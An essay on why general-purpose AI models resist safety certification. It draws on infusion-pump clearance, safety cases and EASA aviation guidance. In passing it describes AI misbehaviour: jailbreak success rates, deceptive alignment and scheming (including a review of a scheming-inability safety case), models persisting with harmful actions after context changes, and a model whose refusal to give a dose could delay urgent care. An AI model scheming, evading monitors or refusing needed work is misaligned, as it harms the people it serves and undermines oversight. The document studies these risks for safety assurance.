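# Why general-purpose AI models are hard to certify for safety-critical use

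## Certification, general-purpose models and the argument in outline

Certification is a formal decision by an authorised body that a product meets stated safety requirements for a stated use. In much of the world, aircraft, cars and many medical devices need a decision of this kind before anyone may sell or operate them, though exactly which products need it depends in law on the purpose the manufacturer declares. The procedures were developed for products with one job. The company that trains a general-purpose AI model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, intends it for many tasks and leaves others to choose among them. Several safety engineers think this makes such models very hard to certify in the usual way. Whether they are right depends on a few separate claims about safety, evidence, testing and commerce, which are easy to confuse.

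Assurance is a broader term than certification. It means the work of producing justified confidence that a system is safe enough, whether or not a certificate follows. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, give it three purposes: it helps developers make the system safe, gives outside evaluators something to assess, and gives the people who deploy the system grounds for trusting it and the conditions under which they may do so. A certifier cannot make a decision until someone has done this work.

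### A syringe pump, from stated use to clearance

A syringe pump uses a motor to push a syringe's plunger slowly, so that a drug enters a patient at a set rate. If the rate is wrong, the drug can injure or kill. The public regulatory summary for one such pump, Baxter Healthcare's Novum IQ, is reproduced by the consultancy Innolitics and shows how a product gets from an idea about its use to a regulator's decision.

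The stated use comes first. Baxter described a pump for delivering drugs, blood products and nutrition into a vein, an artery, the gut or the tissue under the skin. It was for adults, children and newborns in hospitals and outpatient clinics, and trained professionals would operate it. Baxter compared it with an older pump whose stated use also included two routes into the spine, but left those routes out for the new pump. The new pump's motor could presumably push fluid down a spinal catheter just as well, but Baxter did not ask the regulator about that use, so the decision does not cover it.

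The summary also lists the conditions in which the pump should run: 10 to 40 °C, a range of humidity, and air pressure down to 70 kilopascals, roughly the pressure at 3,000 metres. Engineers of self-driving cars call such a list an operational design domain, meaning the set of stated conditions under which a system should work properly. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) mentions road layout, speed limits and weather as typical entries.

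Analysts then identify hazards, which are conditions of a system that could lead to harm. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a syringe pump running at the wrong dosage rate. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, uses a wider category in its 2014 guidance on infusion pumps. It defines an "infusion delivery error" as one where someone selected the right drug, but it arrived at the wrong time, in the wrong dose or volume, in the wrong patient or in the wrong part of the body. Analysts work backwards from the hazard to its causes. Some causes are in the machine, such as a stuck key or a mechanism out of calibration. Many others are outside it, as when a nurse types in the wrong concentration, someone mounts the pump so far above the patient that the drug runs in unintentionally, or warnings appear so often that staff ignore them. The FDA therefore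 counts the patient, the user and the surroundings as parts of the "infusion pump system".

The engineers derive safety requirements from the hazards. These are limits the design must keep to so that a hazard either does not arise or does little damage. For example, the Novum IQ's flow should stay within 5 per cent of the set rate with most syringes under most conditions, though with certain syringes it may run as much as 10 per cent low. The right limit depends on what the pump is used for. The FDA asks manufacturers to justify their accuracy figure for the intended use and, if they name particular fluids, for the range of doses at which those fluids work. A 5 per cent error matters little in a liquid feed, but it may matter a good deal in a drug whose helpful and toxic doses are close together.

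The evidence has to cover the pump's stated use. The FDA wants tests at the limits of the pump's operating range, with the tubing and syringes that hospitals will attach, and under the changes in temperature, pressure and fluid thickness that the stated use would bring. If only some sets of tubing and syringes are tested, it wants a reason why they can represent the rest. Baxter ran bench tests, checked the software, and had people from the intended user group operate the pump in a simulated clinical setting, but it ran no clinical tests.

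Problems with syringe pumps show why the conditions of use matter. The American Hospital Association (2016) reported an FDA warning about running these pumps at low rates, where uneven flow can give a patient too much, too little, or nothing for a while. The FDA had received more than 300 reports about programmable syringe pumps since March 2013, and of the 100 that mentioned a rate, most involved 5 millilitres an hour or less. These figures can't give a failure rate because they don't include how often hospitals run pumps that slowly, and the FDA still thought the benefits of the pumps outweighed the risks. But testing a pump only at a high rate would have provided very little evidence about its safety at the low rates used in a neonatal ward.

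Baxter assembled its material into a safety case: a structured argument, with evidence behind it, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, trace the practice to the British nuclear industry, which took it up in 1965 after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. The FDA divides a safety case into claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. In miniature, for this pump, a claim might be that it will not overdose a newborn. The argument would be that every known cause of overdose has at least one control and that each control works, and the evidence would be the flow measurements, the alarm tests and the user study. (Safety cases have their critics. Habli and colleagues, who advocate them, concede that regulators adopted them largely because they seem sensible, without robust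 evidence that they work.)

After that, people who did not design the pump read the case and look for flaws in it. The FDA received Baxter's submission on 15 April 2021 and "cleared" the pump on 30 August 2022, 502 days later. According to the FDA's *Infusion Pump Glossary*, the agency approves high-risk devices when they are shown to be reasonably safe and effective, whereas it clears moderate- and low-risk devices when they are "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market for the same use. Clearance is therefore a comparison, and somewhat weaker than the word "certificate" suggests. It is still a formal decision by an authorised body about a stated use, so it counts as certification in the sense above.

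The decision applies only to the product as submitted. The FDA expects most modifications to an infusion pump to need a new submission, and the rules that determine which changes need a new assessment are called change control. These rules applied to another Baxter pump, the bag-fed Spectrum IQ. Baxter changed the pump's software and labelling to address the problems behind two recalls, then resubmitted it for review. The FDA (2025) cleared the new version, again only for the indications Baxter had stated.

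### How a general-purpose model gets into a product

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many tasks and that others can adapt. Habli and colleagues emphasise that its makers create it without explicitly considering the final system it will be used in. The developer is the organisation that trains the model, and the integrator is the organisation that builds it into a product for a particular use. A single company can be both, but often the integrator is one of a great many customers, and one the developer has never met.

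In an invented example, a medical-software firm wants doctors to type an order in ordinary words and have a language model turn it into pump settings. This is a smaller step than it sounds, because the Novum IQ pump already accepts settings from a hospital's electronic records, with a clinician confirming them before the infusion starts. Suppose the order is for 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute, the patient is a 3.5-kilogram newborn, and the syringe holds 20 micrograms of the drug per millilitre. The baby needs 0.1 × 3.5 × 60 = 21 micrograms an hour, so the pump should run at 21 ÷ 20 = 1.05 millilitres an hour. If the model misreads the order's micrograms as milligrams, it will set the rate at 1,050 millilitres an hour, which is still inside the pump's overall range of 0.01 to 1,200.

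The firm, as integrator, could call the model directly. Its software would send the order and some written instructions to the developer's servers and read the reply. Or the firm could fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the firm's own examples, such as several thousand old orders paired with the right settings. Fine-tuning changes the model's numerical weights, so the result is no longer quite the model the developer tested. The firm could also leave the weights alone and retrieve the relevant pages of the hospital's drug list to add to the order, or connect the model to tools such as a calculator or the pump itself. A product can combine these methods. McDermid and colleagues would put the justification for retrieval in the purpose-specific part of the safety case, which seems right because the answer then depends partly on the hospital's documents.

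Assessment can happen at either end of this chain. Upstream assessment is done by the developer and covers a model's general capabilities, while downstream assessment covers a product in its context of use. The upstream frameworks that McDermid and colleagues reviewed dealt mostly with whether a model could help people build weapons or mount cyberattacks, or could escape human control. Those are serious questions, but an integrator could have good answers to all of them and still not know how often the model makes basic errors such as turning 1.05 into 1,050.

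### The four premises

The case that general-purpose models are hard to certify runs as follows.

1. Assessors judge safety for a use. Nobody can answer "is it safe?" without knowing what the thing will do, where, and around whom.
2. The evidence must therefore fit that use.
3. Results on general tests do not supply such evidence.
4. Developers have weak reasons to supply it themselves, and they replace their models before anyone else can.

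The conclusion is that general-purpose models resist certification.

Premise 1 comes from the older engineering tradition. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that all the hazards a system poses lie in its environment, so safety only makes sense relative to an environment. If that is so, premise 2 needs little further argument. The FDA applies premise 2 to pumps when it tells manufacturers that each newly developed device should have its own safety case, even if they borrow the layout from an earlier one.

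Bloomfield and Rushby break traditional safety engineering into eight stages: describe the environment, define what the system should do in it, find the hazards, write safety requirements, check that those requirements deal with the hazards, specify how the system will work, build and verify it, and bring everything together in an assurance case (a broader name for a safety case). A developer who does not know the application can hardly carry out the first five, so the integrator, who builds the application, has to do them.

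General-purpose models also raise a separate difficulty: nobody understands in detail how a trained model arrives at a particular output, which makes specification and verification harder. This also applies to a small network trained only to spot pedestrians, even though its use is definite. The four premises concern generality and turnover, so someone could reject all four and still find machine learning hard to certify.

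According to premise 3, an integrator cannot infer from general tests how well the model will do a particular job, though those tests may still have value. McDermid and colleagues observe that upstream work generally assesses risk without a context of use, and the law firm Hogan Lovells, summarising the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, highlights an "evaluation gap" between tests and real-world use. Experiments can measure the size of this gap for a given task, so new data is more likely to strengthen or weaken this premise than the first two.

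Premise 4 makes two claims about companies. The first is that a developer with customers in every trade has little motive to study infusion rates. The second concerns time. If an integrator waited 502 days, as Baxter did, and its supplier withdrew the model on day 300, the integrator would be left with evidence about a product it could no longer build. In *Levers for the Safe Adoption of AI*, a positioning paper for the engineering-safety charity Lloyd's Register Foundation, Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues (2026) argue that a global race has pushed leading developers to put rapid releases ahead of good governance. They also find that organisations buying AI tools frequently lack the information to assess the tools' risks. Both findings come from a review of 333 sources, not from measuring what any one developer does. A contract or a statute might fix the problem of timing, but it would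 not affect premises 1 to 3.

### Two readings of the conclusion

The phrase "resist certification" could mean either that no authority can certify a general-purpose model separately from a product or, much more broadly, that no authority can certify any system that contains one.

If the narrow claim is true, these models are in the same position as much ordinary software. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the US aviation regulator certifies only aircraft, engines and propellers. It considers software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft. Every certified modern airliner therefore contains a lot of software that has no certificate of its own, so the broad claim does not follow from the narrow one.

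The broad claim also requires that nothing else in the system can make up for the missing evidence about the model. Engineers have long assumed the opposite. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, when engineers can offer only weak assurance for one component, the design must generally include another that compensates. One example is a guard, a strongly assured check on the component's behaviour while the system runs. In the invented case, a guard could compare each proposed rate with the hospital's dose limits for that drug and the patient's weight, and block any rate outside them. It would block 1,050 millilitres an hour, but if the limits were loose enough it would allow 2.1, twice what the doctor ordered. A certifier would want to know what would happen to the baby then, and whether the clinician who confirms the setting would notice.

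## Whether safety belongs to a model or to its use

Premise 1 is that assessors can judge safety only for a particular use. McDermid and colleagues illustrate this with one humanoid robot that might work in a care home or a factory.

In the care home, the robot works close to frail people who may move unpredictably. Its engineers would limit the force it can apply to a person and take particular care over its control software. In the factory, the people at risk are more likely to be maintenance staff. The most important control there may well be a way to turn off the robot's autonomy before they start work and turn it back on from a safe distance.

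These controls don't transfer well. A robot that can only push gently won't shift heavy parts, and one that keeps a safe distance from people can't help anyone out of bed. Switching the robot off might even be dangerous in the care home if it was holding someone up. The robot has the same weight, grip and top speed in both buildings, and an engineer could measure these without knowing where it would be used. But the measurements wouldn't show who is likely to get hurt, how badly, or whether stopping is the right response to a fault.

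Safety engineers define safety in a way that depends on where a system is used. In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) judges AI companies' safety policies by an international standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and how much risk is tolerable depends on current social values. The probability, severity and tolerance can all change when the same machine moves to another building. Researchers at a US National Science Foundation workshop defined safety in several ways but agreed that it depends on the setting, according to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025). For example, a robot spilling water matters less in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs assistance.

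### Upstream and downstream assessment

Most safety work on general-purpose models starts upstream, with the model itself. McDermid and colleagues compare this work with the downstream assessment of products roughly as follows.

| | Downstream: a product in use | Upstream: a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a risk | A hazard in one application, with its causes and effects | A capability that could harm society if left unchecked |
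| Underlying idea | Chains of cause and effect between faults and harm | Measurement of capabilities, then correction of the model as it develops |
| Main evidence | Analysis of the design, with deeper checks where failure would do more harm | Benchmarks, field tests and red teaming, in which experts try to make the model misbehave |
| Main controls | Backup and diverse components; critical parts built to a high standard | Further training, input filters and monitoring |

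On the downstream view, nobody can tell whether a capability is hazardous without looking at an application. When McDermid and colleagues wrote, Google DeepMind's safety framework set thresholds for four kinds of capability, including autonomy, a model's ability to acquire resources and run more copies of itself. Those copies might do a great deal of damage, but they might also search for signs of cancer or waste electricity drawing pictures of cats. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) makes a related criticism, that most safety evaluations test isolated prompts and responses and leave out the users and the interface.

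The two kinds of assessment also produce very different numbers. In traditional safety engineering, the target for unsafe failures might be one in a million operations or hours, or lower. For jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get round a model's safeguards, McDermid and colleagues cite success rates in the tens of per cent. More recently, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reported unsafe responses to 11.08 per cent of its test prompts without jailbreaks and 18.65 per cent with them, averaged across models that differed a lot. The gap appears to be about five orders of magnitude. McDermid and colleagues call this a very long way from acceptable, but they also question that judgement, because what is acceptable depends on the context of use.

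The engineering target limits dangerous failures per hour or per operation of a working product, whereas the jailbreak rate is the share of deliberate attacks that produce unsafe answers. To convert a jailbreak rate into a failure rate, an assessor needs to know how often people attack the product and what safeguards could keep a bad answer from causing an injury. Suppose that one request in 10,000 to a hospital tool is an attack, that one attack in five succeeds, and that a guard misses one bad output in 20. The rate of harmful outputs is then 1/10,000 × 1/5 × 1/20, or one in a million, which meets the target. If the same model and guard are used on a public website where one request in 100 is an attack, the rate is one in 10,000, a hundred times too high.

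These invented figures understate the risk, since attackers can try again. If one attempt in five works and the attempts are independent, someone who makes ten has about an 89 per cent chance of at least one success. The calculation also covers only jailbreaks, so it excludes cases where a doctor types an ordinary order and gets the wrong dose back.

### Meeting the designer's intent

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that training a model to reliably do what people want would not establish that it is safe, even if the training succeeded. Khlaaf wrote the paper in March 2023, when people still discussed GPT-3, and posted it to a preprint server in 2026. Models changed a great deal between those dates, but the argument depends mainly on definitions that engineers had settled long before.

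In engineering, a system requirement is a statement of what a system should do to satisfy someone's intent or needs. AI researchers use "value alignment" to mean making a system's goals and behaviour fit human values. Khlaaf treats human values as one of the things stakeholders want, which makes alignment a type of system requirement. Safety concerns the harm a system does to its surroundings, which may result from meeting its requirements as well as from failing to meet them.

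Khlaaf gives the example of a self-driving car with a system requirement to get into the appropriate lane for an approaching turn. The car could fully meet this requirement while cutting in front of a motorcyclist. Engineers might derive from it a safety requirement that the car must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. To write this safety requirement, they have to consider the motorcyclist, the speed limit and how hard a person can reasonably be expected to brake, none of which appears in the instruction to change lanes.

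An alignment researcher could object that people also want not to be hurt, so a properly aligned car would leave room for the motorcyclist. Khlaaf answers that good intentions in a specification don't uncover hazards nobody has thought of, and that engineers still need a risk assessment to look for them. This seems right about engineering practice, but a model with good enough judgement about what would hurt people in unfamiliar situations might stay fairly safe when moved from one use to another. Current evidence for such judgement is not encouraging. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) tested 12 models and found that they tended to persist with nominally safe actions after the situation had changed to make them harmful, often despite correctly predicting the consequences.

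The other half of Khlaaf's argument concerns the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is meant to operate. A self-driving car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow, so assessors use the domain to decide which conditions to examine. General-purpose models have no such domain. Khlaaf concludes that they have so many possible applications that their risks are "intractable" to evaluate, and recommends a separate risk assessment for each intended use. Aviation authorities likewise have no standard procedure for a "generic" vehicle.

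Khlaaf illustrates what a domain for an AI product might contain by listing 17 areas of application, from conservation to defence, and nine roles for a human in the loop, which include correcting the system's mistakes and being there mostly to take the blame. These two lists alone give 153 combinations, without counting differences in the product's interfaces, its data or the groups it might disadvantage.

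"Intractable" is a claim about the amount of work, however, and it is weaker than saying that the safety of a model on its own makes no sense. An assessor with unlimited time could in principle go through every use. Assessors could also save time if a few hazards turned out to be much the same everywhere. (Car engineers do have a procedure for assessing a part before they know which vehicle it will go into, though McDermid and colleagues found this difficult even for an electric motor.)

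### Dangers that travel with the model

Help with weapons looks like a hazard of that sort. If a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, it can do so in a homework helper or a customer-service bot if the user can type freely and the product's own filters fail. The integrator's stated purpose makes little difference, because anyone who wants a pathogen will ignore it. An assessor can also decide that the harm would be intolerable without studying the product's intended use.

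European lawmakers came to a similar view. According to the think tank CERRE (2025), they first designed the EU's AI Act around AI systems in specific contexts, then added parallel rules for general-purpose models when products such as ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models and that can spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning from the developer to the products that others build.

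Ordinary defects can spread in the same way. Singhal points out that a systematic flaw in a model reaches every deployment at once unless something downstream catches it. Reliability engineers call this common-mode failure. McDermid and colleagues ask what would happen if the booking systems for every form of transport failed in the same way at the same time. An assessor who looked only at the railway's system might call the risk tolerable because passengers could take a bus, even though the bus booking system would have failed too.

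Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that even misuse mostly depends on context. A phishing email, for example, might tell someone about an urgent deadline and ask them to open an attachment, as an ordinary email would. The malicious part is in the attachment, which the model has no access to, so a developer could only stop a model writing phishing emails by stopping it writing emails at all. They argue similarly that most of the questions someone would need to ask to build a biological weapon are about synthetic biology in general, so a model that could never help would have to refuse all questions about bioengineering.

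They allow a few exceptions for content that is bad whatever anyone does with it, such as AI-generated sexual images of children. They originally included intimate images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that the model can't determine whether the subject consented. The withdrawn example therefore illustrates their main point well.

Their reassurance about pathogens is dated because it depends on the models and obstacles of March 2024, when they wrote that the information was readily available online and that the hard parts were obtaining materials and doing the laboratory work. Their point about missing context doesn't depend on how capable the models are, but it supports a different conclusion from the one they draw. If nobody can separate dangerous help from legitimate bioengineering, the danger comes with the bioengineering skill,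 which is in the model.

O'Keefe (2024), in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, replied that some safety measures make sense for the model and others for the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements either way don't help. That is sensible, but where to apply safety measures is a slightly different question from whether harm depends on the model or its use. A developer can train a model to refuse a request even if the harm depends entirely on the user, just as a shop can refuse to sell knives to children.

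The weapons example shows that some hazards depend very little on context. It still matters who can reach the model, whether they can type what they like and whether anyone monitors its use. A model that receives only sensor readings from a pump will not help anyone make a pathogen, unless someone steals it and prompts it directly.

### Safety cases for frontier models

Researchers and developers have begun to write safety cases for the most capable general-purpose models, often called frontier models. A safety case has to name an operating environment, so they had to decide what counts as one for a general-purpose model. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) keeps the usual requirement that a system be safe enough "in a given operational context" but uses the phrase broadly, to mean roughly the setting in which people use the model, especially who can access it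 and how. Buhl and colleagues expect this will often be widespread deployment, with many people using the model for whatever they like.

In Buhl and colleagues' sample case, anyone with a free online account can use the model, while an AI assistant watches for abuse and reports it to staff. The aim is to show that the model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. No test could measure so low a rate directly, so the argument relies on "inability": experts decide which capabilities a model would need to do that much harm, and evaluators show that this model doesn't have them. The evaluators leave a margin for improvements, including a year of better prompting and better software around the model. After that year, the developer has to write a new case. Buhl and colleagues offer the case as an illustration and don't claim it would be sufficient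 for a real model.

Such a broad context seems adequate for an inability argument, because a model that can't help with a pathogen on an open website can't do so in a bank either. It becomes a problem when the model has the capability, because the argument then has to rest on safeguards, which can differ from one product to the next.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) of the University of York argue that this literature has borrowed the term "safety case" without enough of the method behind it. (Habli also co-wrote the robot example.) They object that developers typically justify a model after building it, on the grounds that tests at deployment found nothing wrong. They compare this with aerospace, where confidence comes from engineering decisions made throughout development as well as from testing. They want evidence from the whole life of a model, including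 decisions about its training data and how to retire it.

Feakins and colleagues' other main complaint is that, when choosing hazards, some of the work they review counts only catastrophes that cause billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. They consider a model that has learned a badly specified goal, which engineers already recognise as a hazard. They ask whether it becomes one only when the damage could reach billions, and who decides.

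The disagreement is partly about scope. Buhl and colleagues say they cover only catastrophic risks, and that safety cases could cover others. The York researchers also accept safety cases for models, and sketch one whose top-level claim is that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact. It covers two hazards: a model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims. For each, they describe controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. Both sides therefore accept that a safety case can address catastrophic hazards without naming a product, but they disagree about how early the evidence should begin and which hazards it is reasonable to leave out.

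Even a safety case about catastrophic harm can be hard to assess if it leaves the context of use vague. Google DeepMind published an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week for three months assessing it, using an assurance method developed by Bloomfield and Rushby. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that they could not tell whether the argument covered only the language model or also its tools, memory and guardrails. The argument was meant to apply to "internal deployment", which could have meant use by some of DeepMind's staff or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, including those who run Search and Android. DeepMind had not defined severe harm either, so the reviewers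 chose their own thresholds, such as losses above $1 billion or 100 to 1,000 deaths in one incident. They also found no analysis of how rigorous the case needed to be, given what could go wrong.

The reviewers had little contact with the company, and they didn't know whether the case had played any part in a real decision to deploy the model or was only a research exercise. Still, a claim about scheming probably needs more context than a claim about pathogens, because how much stealth a model would need depends on how closely people watch it.

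Singhal's broader criticism is that developers' safety frameworks enforce boundaries that developers drew around one component of a system, which Singhal considers closer to security than to safety. Security measures can reduce real risks, for example by keeping a model away from dangerous tools. But on this view, a company could follow its framework fully while the system containing the model remained unsafe.

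The EU's rules for the most capable models partly address this. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) applies to models and "not AI systems", but developers who sign it accept that their assessments should cover, as far as they can foresee, the system's architecture, its other software and the computing power available when the model runs, because these can affect how well the safeguards work. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adds that prompts, retrieved documents and users' routines also shape a model's behaviour, and concludes that nobody can assess the model's safety properties separately from the surrounding system.

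### Which hazards need a context

That conclusion is a little too strong, and so is premise 1 if it is meant to cover every hazard. A developer can test whether a model will produce sexual images of children without a particular product in mind, and the result means much the same in any product (though an integrator who trains the model further would have to test it again). The risk of someone stealing a model's weights also doesn't depend on the products built on it. A thief gets the model's capabilities without the filters or monitoring, so preventing this harm depends on the developer's own security.

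Assessing the risk that a model will help with weapons or cyberattacks requires a short description of who has access to it. If a developer has good evidence that the model lacks the capability to help, integrators can probably rely on that evidence, as long as they don't add the capability through tools or further training. If the model has the capability, each integrator has to show that its own product doesn't make it available to people who would misuse it.

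A common-mode defect is in the model, but how much it matters depends on how many products share that model and what they do. An assessor looking at only one of those products would struggle to judge this. McDermid and colleagues suggest that national AI regulators could watch for such risks across industries, while existing regulators in fields such as shipping and medicine deal with narrower ones.

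Certifiers of pumps, cars and aircraft spend most of their time on hazards, such as wrong doses and bad lane changes, that they can analyze only with a full account of the use. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a fallback for when the use is unknown, assuming the worst: hostile surroundings, a highly hazardous application and catastrophic consequences. They think the commitments AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul take this approach, but they can find no account of how those worst cases were chosen. Other researchers started from healthcare, law and education and identified quite different hazards.

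Judging a model by its worst possible use works reasonably well for questions about pathogens, because the most dangerous user wants the same help from every product. But it works badly for questions about drug doses, where the safer response can depend on the setting. A model that declines to name a dose when it is unsure is behaving well in a public chatbot, but in an intensive care unit, where a patient may need the drug within minutes, the delay could harm the patient.

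McDermid and colleagues' outline of a safety case can address both sorts of hazard. One module covers the general-purpose model, including its dangerous capabilities and guardrails, and other modules cover the model as adapted to a purpose and the system around it. A developer could write the general-purpose module once for all its customers. The claim that a hospital's ordering tool won't confuse micrograms with milligrams would belong in one of the other modules, and the integrator would have to find the evidence for it.

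## What an assessment made for one use consists of

Few people would dispute premise 2, that evidence about a product has to fit its use, before seeing how much evidence it requires. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS), published in 2021 by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York, describes this work for machine learning in six stages: setting the scope, writing requirements for the model, managing data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, engineers gather evidence and write part of the argument for the safety case.

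The York team's running example is a camera system that detects pedestrians at a crossing. Their method fits best where the people making the safety case also control the training. An integrator who buys a language model trained on web text doesn't control its training. The invented hospital tool, which turns typed orders into pump settings, shows where this lack of control matters and where it doesn't.

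### Six stages with a bought-in model

Engineers start with the whole system. They describe where it will run, take the safety requirements from the hazard analysis, and decide how much of each requirement the model must meet. Suppose a dangerous error is a rate at least double, or at most half, what the doctor ordered, and the hospital will tolerate one such error reaching a patient per 100 million orders. If the dose-limit guard and the confirming clinician together miss one in 100 dangerous errors, the model may make one per million orders. That limit should be lower if most of the model's errors are plausible, because those are the hardest to catch. An integrator that buys the model can do this work as well as one that builds its own, because none of it depends on how the model was trained.

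Next, the engineers turn that share into requirements on the model's inputs and outputs. In the York example, a car that must stop for people on a crossing needs a detector that finds each person's position in the camera image accurately enough and from far enough away. Some requirements concern performance, such as the limit of one dangerous error per million orders. Others concern robustness, meaning that performance holds up across the range of inputs the model will receive. For example, doctors type "mcg", "µg" and "micrograms", misspell drug names and leave out spaces, and the tool has to handle all of these. An integrator can write these requirements for a bought model as easily as for its own. But the developer trained the bought model without them, so the integrator can only use them to test the finished model, not to guide how it is built.

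Buying a model instead of building one causes the most difficulty at the data stage. Hawkins and colleagues want engineers to specify the data under four headings before collecting it. For the ordering tool, relevance would mean real infusion orders from hospitals like the ones that will use it. Completeness would mean including newborns, rare drugs and badly typed orders. Accuracy would mean that pharmacists had checked the answers marked as correct. Balance would mean that common orders didn't swamp the rest. The developer of a web-trained model never wrote such a specification, so it could not show that its data met one, even if it handed over every document. The training text may contain millions of doses, some from textbooks and some from people guessing on forums, but no one selected them for use with an infusion pump.

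Not knowing what is in the model's training data also makes testing harder. If the integrator tests the model on published orders, those orders and their answers may have been in that data. Auditors call this data leakage. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the common pitfalls encountered in auditing machine-learning systems for TÜV AUSTRIA, a testing and certification company. An integrator can avoid most leakage by using recent, unpublished orders from its own hospitals, though it may still have trouble proving that they weren't in the training data.

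In the training stage, engineers record which kinds of model they tried and why they chose one, then check the chosen model against the requirements with test data kept for that purpose. The developer of a bought model probably has detailed records, but they concern different goals, and the developer may well regard them as trade secrets. The integrator can document which models it compared, how it worded the instructions, and what examples it used for any fine-tuning. AMLAS can cover those examples properly because the integrator chooses them, but they add only a little to everything the model learned before.

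Verification follows, and Hawkins and colleagues want people outside the training team to do it with data the training team has never seen. This precaution matters for prompts too. Suppose an integrator tries 20 wordings of its instructions on the same 500 orders, and every wording has a true dangerous-error rate of 1 per cent. Each should produce about five errors. But if their mistakes are unrelated, there is a better than even chance that at least one wording will produce a single error or none. The integrator would choose that wording and report an error rate of 0.2 per cent or less, which a test on new orders would correct.

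For small networks, verifiers may also be able to prove mathematically that certain failures cannot occur. They cannot do this for a language model. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) explains that exact methods need full access to the network's weights and become impractical beyond a few thousand artificial neurons. But testing needs only inputs and outputs, so an integrator can test a bought model nearly as well as the developer could, and often better, because it has the orders.

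In the final stage, deployment, engineers connect the model to the rest of the system, test the two together in realistic scenarios, and monitor whether the assumptions behind the earlier evidence still hold. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the integrator needs some assurance that the developer has not changed the model since the integrator tested it.

An integrator that buys the model can therefore still carry out most of the AMLAS stages, but it lacks much of the evidence about data and training. Whether correct results on enough unseen orders can make up for that missing evidence depends on how low the failure rate has to be.

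### Aviation's version of the method

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in Europe, is turning a similar approach into rules. It calls the work of justifying a trained model "learning assurance". In a conference paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes the wider category of AI assurance as evidence that a system performs its intended function safely and reliably within a declared operational domain. The evidence includes requirements, robustness tests, and control over versions and over how engineers collect, select and label data. EASA adds that a machine-learning model's behaviour can't be separated from its data and learning process, so an applicant can't easily disclaim responsibility for the training.

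EASA also suggests questions that an authority might ask an applicant. Several make little sense for a language model until someone has chosen a use for it, such as what decision the system may influence, where its operational domain ends, and what nobody should use it for. Others ask whether the test evidence covers abnormal conditions and rare cases. EASA wants the effort put into an assessment to depend on the risk and on how much people rely on the output. If someone fully and independently checks everything a software tool produces, the tool may need no formal qualification.

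EASA has developed these ideas in a series of non-binding concept papers and has begun to turn them into regulations. The documents differ in which kinds of AI they cover.

| Document | Status | Main coverage | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept paper, Issue 02 (March 2024) | Guidance | Machine learning, including deep learning | Filed under "hybrid AI", for a later issue |
| First regulatory proposal (10 November 2025) | Consultation over, replies pending in September 2026 | Supervised and unsupervised learning, for systems that assist people or work with them | Left for a later extension |
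| Concept paper, proposed Issue 03 (3 June 2026) | Draft guidance | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation | Apparently included, with limits |
| Second regulatory proposal (planned for 2026) | In preparation in September 2026 | Applies the general framework to separate fields of aviation | No stated plan |

In its 2024 concept paper, EASA worked through examples that each have one job, such as a visual landing aid, a taxiing system, a tool that suggests radio frequencies to pilots, and software that looks for damage in X-ray images. The paper says large language models are part of EASA's roadmap, but its guidance applies only to the narrower group of techniques.

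Two articles on the 2025 proposal, Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) and Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, report that generative models will be added to the framework later. They describe the second proposal as applying the general framework to the rules for each field. According to the EASA terms of reference, these include the rules for aircrew, air traffic controllers, aerodromes and ground handling. The plan does not commit EASA to covering language models in the second proposal. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported in September that comments on the first proposal had closed in March and that EASA had not yet answered them.

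It is less clear whether the June 2026 paper covers language models. EASA's announcement (2026) named reinforcement learning and symbolic AI as additions but did not mention language models. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post with no named author, summarises the paper's opening chapters and says that they explicitly cover language models. According to this summary, EASA would allow off-the-shelf models only where a failure would do limited harm, and only after their performance had been carefully evaluated. The summary also says that the paper covers AI built for specific jobs and treats artificial general intelligence as beyond what anyone can currently certify.

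If the summary is right, EASA would require the applicant to declare a narrow use for a general-purpose model, then limit how dangerous that use could be. That would be consistent with the narrow claim that nobody can certify such a model on its own, but count against the broad one. The approach would still be draft guidance. EASA's only published proposal for rules excludes generative models, so an applicant with a language model in the cockpit would have to negotiate the evidence case by case.

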